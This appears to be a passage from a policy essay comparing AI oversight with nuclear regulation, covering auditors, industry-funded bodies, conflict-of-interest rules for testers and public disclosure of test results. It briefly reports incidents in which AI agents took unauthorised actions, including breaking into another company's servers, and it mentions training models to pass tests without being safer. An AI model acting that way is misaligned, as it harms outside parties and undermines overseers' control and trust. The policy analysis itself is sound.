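The American plans all resemble Gujarat's system before its reform, in that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An American AI company has more to lose from a scandal than an Indian textile mill, and journalists watch it more closely, so its auditors may well be more honest. But credit rating agencies were also famous American firms with reputations to protect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created risky mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate them, and many of the top ratings proved worthless.

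Illinois could fix much of this cheaply by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them to developers at random, setting their fees, and having a public institute repeat some of their work. Developers would still pay for the audits, so taxpayers would pay only for the repeat checks.

### A brokers' regulator for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different private body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, who analysed the plan for the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the process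 had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States. Within days of Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

A single body would have a large advantage over competing IVOs, because a developer could not leave it for a more lenient rival. The final stage would also give the United States something close to a nuclear licence, since companies would need to go through testing before release.

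Industry money would still create a conflict of interest. FINRA limits this by requiring that public members of its board outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection can weaken over time if the public members acquire interests that draw the board away from the public's concerns. An AI board would be especially vulnerable because many of the people qualified to sit on it have worked for developers, advise them or own their shares.

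National security creates a problem that FINRA has never had. If testers discovered that a model could identify a new way into power grids, that result would be useful to an enemy. Foreign spies would try hard to get into a body that held unreleased models from every leading company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a general rating, giving the developer its results, and keeping dangerous details classified. They would let a small group with security clearances use intelligence to improve the tests, but would not let the government write the tests.

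Nguyen and colleagues would also divide the body's work among separate institutions. Organisations with no AI industry money would write the standards, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. This would keep companies from writing the standards they must meet. But money from outside the industry has to come from governments or charities, so a government that disliked the standards could still cut the funding. Nguyen and colleagues also think the science of testing is too immature to certify that a particular model is safe, so they would have the body certify a company's testing and monitoring processes instead.

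A FINRA for AI would also be subject to presidential influence. The SEC supervises FINRA, and after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so SEC supervision is close to supervision by the White House. A private body may still be harder for the President to control than an ordinary agency, because the President would have to work through its supervisor. If Congress removed the supervisor to prevent this, a court might well find that it had unlawfully given government power to a private body.

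### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry-funded overseer, in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, regularly visit each reactor site and watch how people work. INPO gives its assessment to the plant's owner in confidence. A poor rating can raise the owner's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets them.

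INPO seems to have worked fairly well, partly because one utility's accident could ruin the others. Most utilities in 1979 were also local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching each other to run reactors safely. AI companies also have a reason to prevent each other's accidents, since a disaster caused by one model could bring strict rules for all of them. But OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and neither would want a rival's engineers examining how its next model works. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own staff, with strict limits on what they could tell other members.

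INPO also works alongside a regulator that can close a plant. In the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing assessment in early 1988, and the company's top executives soon left. The owner could ignore INPO's criticism until the NRC stopped the reactors. The auditors hired under the White House accord will not have a regulator with comparable power to support them. The nearest federal equivalent so far is the export order against Anthropic, which came with no published safety standard that an auditor could have used to check compliance.

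## Staff who come from AI companies and rules for those who leave

A public institute that repeats an auditor's tests needs staff who can get past a model's safeguards at least as well as the auditor. Many people with this skill learned it at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and many could return for far more money.

Staff who come from AI developers and staff who leave to join them create different problems. Someone who comes from a developer may still own its shares, have friends there and think as its managers do. The remedies are to sell the shares, disclose the ties and step aside from decisions in which they have a stake (recusal). Someone who hopes to join a developer may treat it leniently or, after joining, use old friendships to influence the institute. The usual remedies are a waiting period before the new job (a cooling-off rule) and a ban on lobbying former colleagues.

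### What the NRC asks of its staff

NRC employees follow the ethics laws that cover all American federal staff, plus some rules of the agency's own.

| When | Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Commissioners and many staff, with their spouses and young children, may not own shares in companies on the NRC's list | Profiting from a decision |
| First year | Staff normally stay out of cases involving a recent employer | Loyalty to old colleagues |
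| During a job search | Staff must stay out of matters affecting a company once they discuss a job with it | Going easy on a future employer |
| After leaving | Nobody may ever represent a company before the government in a specific case they worked on | Switching sides |
| First year after leaving | Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for anyone | Selling access |

Under these rules, an NRC engineer can leave the agency and immediately start work at a utility. She could help the utility design a cooling system, but if she had reviewed that system for the NRC, she couldn't argue to the agency for its approval. A country that barred AI testers from working for developers would therefore go further than the American nuclear model.

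The ban on shares is easier to defend for AI than for reactors. AI has only a few leading developers, so a bad result for one may help its rivals. A tester with Anthropic shares could step aside from every Anthropic case and still profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. So an AI body needs to ban shares in all the main developers, using a list like the NRC's list of nuclear companies, rather than rely on staff stepping aside from cases that involve a company they hold shares in.

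Recruits with most of their savings in their old employer may find it hard to sell their shares if the company is private. Selling should become easier if OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with the stock market listings they are preparing. In the meantime, an institute could require recruits to sell at the next opportunity and keep them off tests of leading models until they have sold.

The NRC also worries about inspectors who stay at one plant too long. It stations resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, where they have an office, walk the site daily and live nearby. Their children may go to school with the plant manager's. The NRC has traditionally moved inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't start to think of the plant's staff as colleagues. The drawback is that a new inspector needs time to learn which pumps are unreliable.

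An AI institute could rotate the people who lead its testing of each developer. Seven years would be far too long, because generations of models are replaced in that time, but two years might work. Rotation would also keep testers from spending a whole career dealing with one potential employer. Rotation would be harder at CAISI, where moving one or two people might leave nobody who understood a company's systems.

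### Japan's retired officials

In Japan, senior officials traditionally retired into well-paid jobs at companies their ministry oversaw, a custom called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 the industry ministry counted 68 former officials who had taken jobs at power companies over the previous fifty years. One of them, Toru Ishida, had run the ministry's energy agency. He became an adviser to TEPCO a few months after leaving government and resigned in April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident began.

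*Amakudari* was more dangerous than an ordinary job offer because the ministry often arranged the jobs. A young inspector who angered a utility could endanger the retirement jobs of the senior officials who decided promotions, so the inspector might be lenient even with no wish to work for a utility. A waiting period for individuals would only partly fix this, because the senior officials would still want the jobs when it ended.

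Japan has since barred ministries from finding jobs for their officials. It also adopted a "no-return rule" that in principle stops staff at its new nuclear regulator from transferring back to ministries that promote nuclear power. AISI has the kind of weakness this rule addresses. Its staff are civil servants, and an ambitious one may want to move next to the business department or the team that promotes AI for the prime minister. Rules about taking jobs at companies such as OpenAI would not cover those moves.

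### Is there a navy for AI?

American nuclear regulators have never had to rely entirely on the utilities for experts. The US Navy has trained thousands of people to run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, and the Energy Department's national laboratories employ specialists in reactor physics and materials. These people have loyalties too, but they can gain expertise without working for a company the NRC regulates.

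AI has smaller pools of this kind in universities, intelligence agencies, non-profits that do research for government, and non-profit testers such as METR. UKTN (2024) reported that Christopher Summerfield was joining AISI from Oxford. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, who became AISI's interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hansen notes in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* that Fall came to CAISI after nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

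But the navy runs real reactors, whereas none of these places trains models as large as the companies do. This matters more for some jobs than others. A good hacker can learn to attack a model's safeguards without having trained a model, but someone who has to judge whether a developer's training records hide a problem will probably need to have seen such records before. Nguyen and colleagues propose training new testers by paying for students' degrees in return for public service, as American intelligence agencies do, and offering stable careers in testing. This seems the best long-term answer, though a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 could not help much until the 2030s.

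The AI Security Institute (AISI) may be the closest equivalent so far to the nuclear navy as a source of trained people for a regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff, and those who learn to test models there could later move to a regulator. But AISI still relies on AI developers for many of its senior staff, including people who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Who has moved

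People from AI companies have moved into some of the most senior technical posts in government AI bodies. Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led research teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models with what people want, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

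Hiring from AI developers doesn't seem to have made AISI timid, since it keeps finding vulnerabilities in those companies' products. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several that AISI found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI has far fewer people to look for them.

Elizabeth Kelly's move from CAISI to Anthropic is the clearest example in the other direction. She was CAISI's first director and oversaw its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left that February. She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nothing suggests that she favored the company, but a future director negotiating with Anthropic will know that it hired the first one.

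Other leaders have left for work outside AI companies. Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, in October 2026 (CSIS, 2026). Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit to research alignment, though founding a research organisation is an option for very few evaluators.

Developers have also been hiring from the White House. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) that Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined Anthropic in September 2026. It also reported that OpenAI confirmed soon afterwards that it had hired Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the National Cyber Director. The Next Web (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI plan, was due to join OpenAI in July.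 Lind and Huang never worked for CAISI, but they came from the two offices whose heads reportedly now help manage it.

Matt Clifford was the British prime minister's AI adviser until July 2025. A year later he was both chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and the Anthropic executive who deals with governments, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA licenses Anthropic's technology. Clifford resigned as chair but agreed, at a minister's request, to stay for two more months with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The safeguards may have worked, but he would not have needed them if the government had made him choose between the two jobs at the start.

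Well-known moves to or from the EU AI Office are harder to find. Its staff work under the Commission's general rules. For two years after leaving, they must report new jobs, which the Commission can forbid or restrict. Senior officials also normally can't lobby their former colleagues for a year. This approach is more flexible than a fixed ban, but it depends on the Commission being willing to forbid jobs when necessary.

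### Collin Burns

The Commerce Department chose the researcher Collin Burns to lead CAISI in April 2026, but he was out of the job within days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic.

The first report, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), came from the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell wrote that the department had picked Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

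The Washington Post, as summarised by Hansen, reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer likewise reports that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, and attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce for its specific justification in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

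The accounts differ on whether Burns had started, who made the decision and why. The first two differences may be small. Burns could have been in his first week and still filling in forms, and the White House could have objected and left Commerce to announce a change of mind. "A different direction" is hardly a reason, so dislike of Anthropic is the only real explanation on offer. It fits the timing, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court. It is more plausible that the White House heard about the appointment late than that anyone overlooked his employer, which was on his public LinkedIn profile.

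Appointing Burns raised a legitimate concern. A director who had just left Anthropic should have stayed out of decisions about the company for a year or so. Two months later, the government was deciding whether to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and Burns would have had to leave that decision to a deputy. Recusal works well for one tester among fifty but badly for a director, who would miss some of the most important cases.

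But no public account mentions Burns refusing to sell shares or recuse himself from cases. The administration also did not remove everyone who had worked for an AI developer, since Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, still headed AI safety at CAISI that summer. If the reports are right, officials removed Burns because they disliked one company, which is a political test rather than a conflict-of-interest rule. Under a conflict rule written in advance, he would have known what he had to give up, and the same rule would have applied to someone from a company the President liked. The episode may also put off other good candidates, who would have to resign from a well-paid job before finding out whether the White House objected to their former employer.

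### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The evidence that regulators go easy on their future employers is mixed. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the SEC, the financial markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough each result was, using measures such as the damages recovered and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined law firms that defend such companies got tougher results on average, not the softer ones we would expect if they had been trying to please those firms. The likely reason is that law firms want to hire lawyers who know how to win.

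Patent examiners seem to favor firms that might hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) compared examiners' decisions with their later careers and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Better applications don't fully explain the pattern, because later inventors cited the resulting patents less often.

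Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020), a study of credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's, helps to reconcile the two. Analysts who later moved to investment banks were generally more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities, except on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. The hope of a better job apparently made them work harder in general but distorted the few ratings where the employer had something to gain. Von Knebel cites a similar pattern, in which regulatory commissioners who later joined the industry became more favorable to it in their last year in office.

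None of these officials tested AI, and the studies all compare people who chose different careers, so they can't fully separate the effect of a job offer from differences between the people. But they suggest that AI staff who write the summaries of test results are a greater concern than technical testers. A tester can probably impress OpenAI most by breaking its safeguards, since the company needs people who can do that. The person who writes the summary is more like a patent examiner, because they could describe the same result as a "serious weakness" or "some room for improvement", and the company cares a lot which one the public reads.

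### A two-year rule for a 28-year-old

Suppose AISI employs a 28-year-old who tests whether models can hack into computer networks. She has been there three years, and an AI developer wants to hire her. Should the law make her wait two years before taking the job?

The pay gap is large. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to civil service salaries, and its job advertisements in 2025 offered total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Anthropic was advertising research jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000, not including any shares. Suppose she earns £100,000 and the developer offers £300,000. If she spends the two years at a university or non-profit on her present pay, the rule costs her £400,000.

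That is £133,000 for each of her three years at AISI, more than her whole salary. Even if she had thought when she joined that she had only a 50% chance of wanting such a job, the expected cost would have been about £67,000 a year. A sensible 25-year-old might well have gone straight to the developer. The rule would also make it harder to recruit people from developers who might give the government two years, because they couldn't easily go back.

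The public would benefit because the rule would make her less tempted to soften a report, but perhaps not by much at her age. She may work for another 35 years, so a job that starts in two years is still well worth having. The same delay would matter much more to a 60-year-old director, who might have only five years of work left. A long waiting period therefore does the least to discourage young staff from softening reports, and they are also the staff it is most likely to drive away.

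Other rules can do most of the work:

| Rule | Softening a report | Carrying secrets to a rival | Lobbying old colleagues | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban on working for developers | Helps somewhat | Prevents it | Mostly prevents it | About £400,000 |
| Recusal as soon as job talks begin | Helps from then on | No effect | No effect | Almost nothing |
| Review of her recent reports | Helps | No effect | No effect | Almost nothing |
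| Six months' paid leave | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Delays it | About £100,000 |
| Two-year lobbying ban | No effect | No effect | Prevents it | Almost nothing |

Recusal doesn't cover the time before a company contacts an evaluator, when she may already be hoping for a job there. American law addresses the same problem at credit rating agencies by requiring them to review an analyst's recent ratings when the analyst leaves for a company the agency rated. A similar review would suit AI well. If AISI kept access to the version of the model she had tested, a colleague could rerun a sample of her tests and reread her conclusions. Knowing about this review in advance would give her a reason to be honest even while she was hoping for an offer.

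Protecting secrets is a better reason for a waiting period. She may have seen unreleased models from three companies and knows which questions AISI will ask the next one. Her new employer could use this knowledge to beat a rival or, worse, to train a model that passes AISI's tests without being safer. She would have a duty of confidentiality, but she can't forget what she knows. And if Google thought that AISI's testers would soon be working for OpenAI, it might show them less. But these secrets go out of date quickly. Six months would give AISI time to change its tests and the companies time to release their models. At full salary, the wait would cost the government £50,000 and her £100,000 in lost earnings, a quarter of what a two-year ban would cost.

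A lobbying ban would hardly affect staff who leave to do research. It matters more for former directors and policy staff, whose contacts can be worth a lot. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, although their knowledge of policy had not changed. Clients had evidently been paying partly for access. Britain already bars its most senior officials from lobbying the government for two years after they leave, and extending the ban to everyone senior at AISI would have few drawbacks.

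A ban on joining a developer for a year or two is justified for the head of an institute. Directors decide what the institute publishes and know every company's secrets, and there are few enough of them that the government could afford to pay them while they wait. For staff below that level, the US rule for senior bank examiners is a useful compromise. It bars examiners for a year from working for a bank where they recently led the examinations, but lets them join any other. Under a similar rule, an AI tester who had led the work on Anthropic's models could join Google after a shorter gap to protect secrets.

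Such rules also have to cover whoever can change a finding, and in Washington that may no longer be CAISI's own staff. If White House officials can delay or rewrite a report on a model, they need the same restrictions as the director who signed it.

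## Public records and open proceedings

Rules on owning shares and accepting job offers cannot stop every official from softening a report, so outsiders need a way to notice when one does. In nuclear regulation, the main way is the public docket, the open file of applications, analyses, comments and reasons behind a regulator's decision.

Suppose a company wants a thinner containment wall than the NRC's engineers have asked for, and an executive talks a senior official into accepting it. If the file is public, an outsider such as a retired engineer in the next town can see that the staff wanted 120 centimetres in March and accepted 90 in October, with no new calculation in between. She can object, and if the agency dismisses her objection, she may be able to go to court. American judges generally assess an agency's decision on the evidence and reasons it had at the time, so an unexplained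 concession is a legal weakness. Most of the benefit probably comes earlier, because an official who expects outsiders to read the file has a reason to refuse the concession.

Open files also help the industry, which can pay people to read them. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. A docket does much less to prevent capture if nobody outside the industry has the time and skill to use it.

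### One reactor licence, from filing to court

The NRC is rewriting many of its procedures, but its long-standing process for a new reactor runs roughly like this:

1. The company files an application, often thousands of pages long. NRC staff check that it is complete, give it a docket number and put the public version in an online library.
2. Staff send the company written questions. The questions and answers go into the same library, and the public can usually watch meetings between the two sides.
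3. People whose interests the reactor may affect, typically because they live nearby, have 60 days from the official notice to request a hearing. They must identify a specific fault in the application and support the claim with facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to hear them.
4. Staff publish a draft environmental review. Anyone may comment, and the final version has to respond.
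5. Staff publish a safety evaluation, which explains why they think the design meets the rules. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards publishes its own letter.
6. The commissioners hold a hearing, vote and issue a written decision.
7. A party to the case can ask a federal appeals court to overturn the licence.

NRC staff who disagree with their managers can also file a "differing professional opinion", which forces a review of their safety concern, though Stein thinks the process is inefficient.

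For outsiders, becoming a party to the licensing case matters most, because only a party can challenge the licence in court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas had commented on the environmental review of a private storage site for spent nuclear fuel but had not become a party, so the Supreme Court ruled that it could not challenge the licence.

At least one public hearing has exposed something a regulator would have preferred to keep quiet. In 1972 and 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission held 125 days of hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its water. The Union of Concerned Scientists used the hearings to question the Commission's own engineers, and several revealed doubts about the official standards. The Commission then tightened those standards, for instance by lowering the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel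 from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Without the hearings, the engineers' doubts might have stayed in internal memos.

### Withholding one passage at a time

Reactor files contain plenty of information that the public should not see, but the NRC withholds passages instead of whole documents wherever it can. To protect a trade secret, a company must mark the exact text, explain in a sworn statement why disclosure would harm the company, and supply a second copy with only that text blanked out, and the NRC can still reject the claim.

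Security details get stronger protection. Federal law bars the NRC from publishing information such as the layout of a plant's alarms or the tactics of its guards. After a security inspection, the agency tells the public whether inspectors found a problem and whether it was more than minor, but doesn't say what the problem was. People with an accepted objection to a licence can sometimes read withheld pages if they promise a licensing board to keep them secret. To read classified material, they also need a security clearance.

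A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC took its entire website offline while staff looked for anything that could help terrorists, then restored much of the material in stages. So if a safety agency suddenly stops sharing information, that doesn't prove it has been captured, but it is more worrying if nobody reviews the material item by item afterwards.

### Do hearings take too long?

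Critics of the NRC think its hearings add months and legal bills to an already slow process. They have a fairly strong case against the hearing that commissioners must hold on a new reactor even if nobody has objected. It takes place after the staff and the safeguards committee have finished their reviews, and no opponent takes part. In 2024 the Commission began conducting these hearings in writing. Kairos's second test reactor was the first to go through the new procedure and got its permit that November, about three months after staff finished their review.

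The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set a two-year limit on hearings for certain new reactors at existing nuclear sites, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to streamline its public hearings. Outsiders lose very little when an uncontested hearing is dropped, as long as the application, staff questions and safety evaluation all remain public.

Hearings that outsiders request are harder to give up. In 2012 a tube in a new steam generator leaked at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. The owner wanted to restart one reactor at reduced power, and NRC staff were handling this through letters to the company. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that this amounted to changing the plant's licence. In May 2013 a licensing board agreed, which gave the public a right to a hearing. Less than a month later the owner closed the plant permanently, citing uncertainty over when it could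 restart.

Someone who shares Devanney's views would say that a procedural ruling contributed to California's loss of more than 2,000 megawatts of clean power. Friends of the Earth would say that it kept a reactor with faulty equipment from restarting based on private correspondence. Both are partly right, and the case shows that a right to contest a decision has real drawbacks when the applicant is losing money every day. Even a fast hearing would be far too slow for an AI developer that plans to release a model in a month.

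### What the public learns about an AI test

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, specialists from other agencies could take part, and some of the testing could be classified. The results inform the government and help developers improve their products. Only a small share of the evaluations have become public reports.

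The public mostly learns about such tests from the developer, which usually publishes a safety document with each major model. These documents can be informative, and some list flaws that AISI found. But the company decides which of a tester's findings to repeat and how to word them, as a utility would if it wrote the main public account of an NRC inspection.

Laws in Europe and California now require some disclosure, but part of it goes only to the authorities.

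| | Public | Authority only |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data; the Commission's list of the most advanced models; short versions of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Technical documentation; full safety frameworks and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | The company's safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risks from models that the company uses internally; reports of critical safety incidents |

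California's rule on redactions resembles the NRC's. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. However, no agency checks the developer's reasons before publication. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, although the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary of them from 2027.

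Neither system has an equivalent of the NRC's safety evaluation. The developer writes almost everything the public sees, and no official has to explain in public why the developer's evidence was good enough.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to come closer to this. In late 2024, under its original name, it and AISI published joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the change of administration, its best-known reports were about Chinese models that anyone can download:

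- In September 2025 it judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of their censorship, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.
- In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

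On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the page was gone by 11 May. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The announcement named the companies and described the agreements only in general terms, so it seems unlikely that it could have helped an attacker.

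In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the President's new executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman gave the Journal no reason for the pause and described the President's AI agenda as the work of many agencies. The Journal also described a turf war, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

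Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected later that month in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) supported a large role for the National Security Agency in testing, but thought that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

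The pause was not complete. CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out two weeks after the date on that report. Both covered hacking, one of the dangers people were worried about when the pause began.

In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked why the department had removed documents about the testing agreements and blocked reports, and requested answers by 1 September. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats summarised the letter in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack of Permanent Leadership* (2026).

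CAISI's reports show the gap Khanna described. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered censorship, but its GLM-5.2 report has sections only on general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards. Publishing a finding that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party talking points would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, so those worries don't explain the omission. CAISI may have been short of staff or had other priorities.

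By November the Associated Press was reporting, in the story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is too strong if research includes guidance, because on 24 November CAISI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But guidance on how to test models does not replace published test results.

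The AI Security Institute (AISI) has stayed much more open. It has published its evaluations and, despite the risk to its reputation, a report on an incident in its own testing in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Sixty pages, all withheld

The same executive order, signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could have up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model before release. Officials finished the framework by the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

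This kind of secrecy can lead to capture even if nobody intends it. A company that helped shape the rules knows how to satisfy them, while a smaller rival has to guess. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Secrecy can also reduce safety. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* raises the concern that companies that know little about the reviews may not volunteer for them.

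The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records and sue if it refuses. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme without seeing its terms, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. The group asked only for the text, the participants, and the rules for who gets early access, not for the classified tests or thresholds.

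The government's first response that month was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October, the government refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

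Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and another was a draft of the executive order. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early. The government called these messages confidential because the names came from the companies' customer lists.

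The government relied partly on a national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption applies only to properly classified records, yet in August a White House official had reportedly said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either someone classified the document afterwards, which the rules sometimes allow, or the government's claim or the official's remark is wrong.

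The lawsuit still forced the government to list each record it was withholding and give a legal reason. Outsiders now know when officials finished the framework and that it is only seven pages long, and a judge can examine the claim that releasing even one paragraph would be too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act, one of the AI bills in Congress, could limit such lawsuits because it includes an exemption from freedom-of-information law.

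### Would publication help attackers?

Publishing details of AI evaluations would sometimes do harm. If CAISI reported that a particular model could break into a particular brand of router when the user posed as a repair technician, a criminal could copy the method. Even a score alone might help a foreign intelligence service decide which company's unreleased model was worth stealing. Published test questions would also help developers train a model to the test.

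But these are reasons to withhold particular facts, often only for a while. Once a model is on sale, criminals can try it themselves. The July report on Kimi K3 found that, in one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Publishing that result gives network owners a reason to hurry while telling criminals almost nothing about how to carry out an attack. The GLM-5.2 report even included hacking scores for leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off. A month after the instruction to stop, at least some officials evidently thought scores like these were safe to publish.

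A much more dangerous event led to a lot of disclosure. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Protect Democracy notes that all this took roughly six weeks.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, sensibly argued in the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark used to test models, but no good reason to hide how the programme works. The security argument can justify a pause of a few weeks to review what CAISI publishes, as the NRC did with its website, but it poorly explains six months of selective silence or a secret rulebook.

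### A docket for one model

A docket like a nuclear regulator's could work for AI if it sorted documents by how much harm publishing them could do and when that harm could occur. For example, a developer might give CAISI a new model on day 1 and plan to release it on day 30.

| Treatment | Documents | What the public does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Public on day 1 | Notice that a review has begun; the agreement with the developer; the types of danger that CAISI will test for; the officials who can change the report | Nothing |
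| Public on day 30, with redactions | The developer's own safety report; CAISI's result for each danger, with any dissent from its staff; requests for changes from the developer or other officials; reasons for the final conclusion | Training methods, exact test questions and the details of unfixed flaws, each with a stated reason |
| Published late | How testers got past the safeguards; old test questions | These stay secret until 90 days after a fix, or until CAISI replaces the questions |
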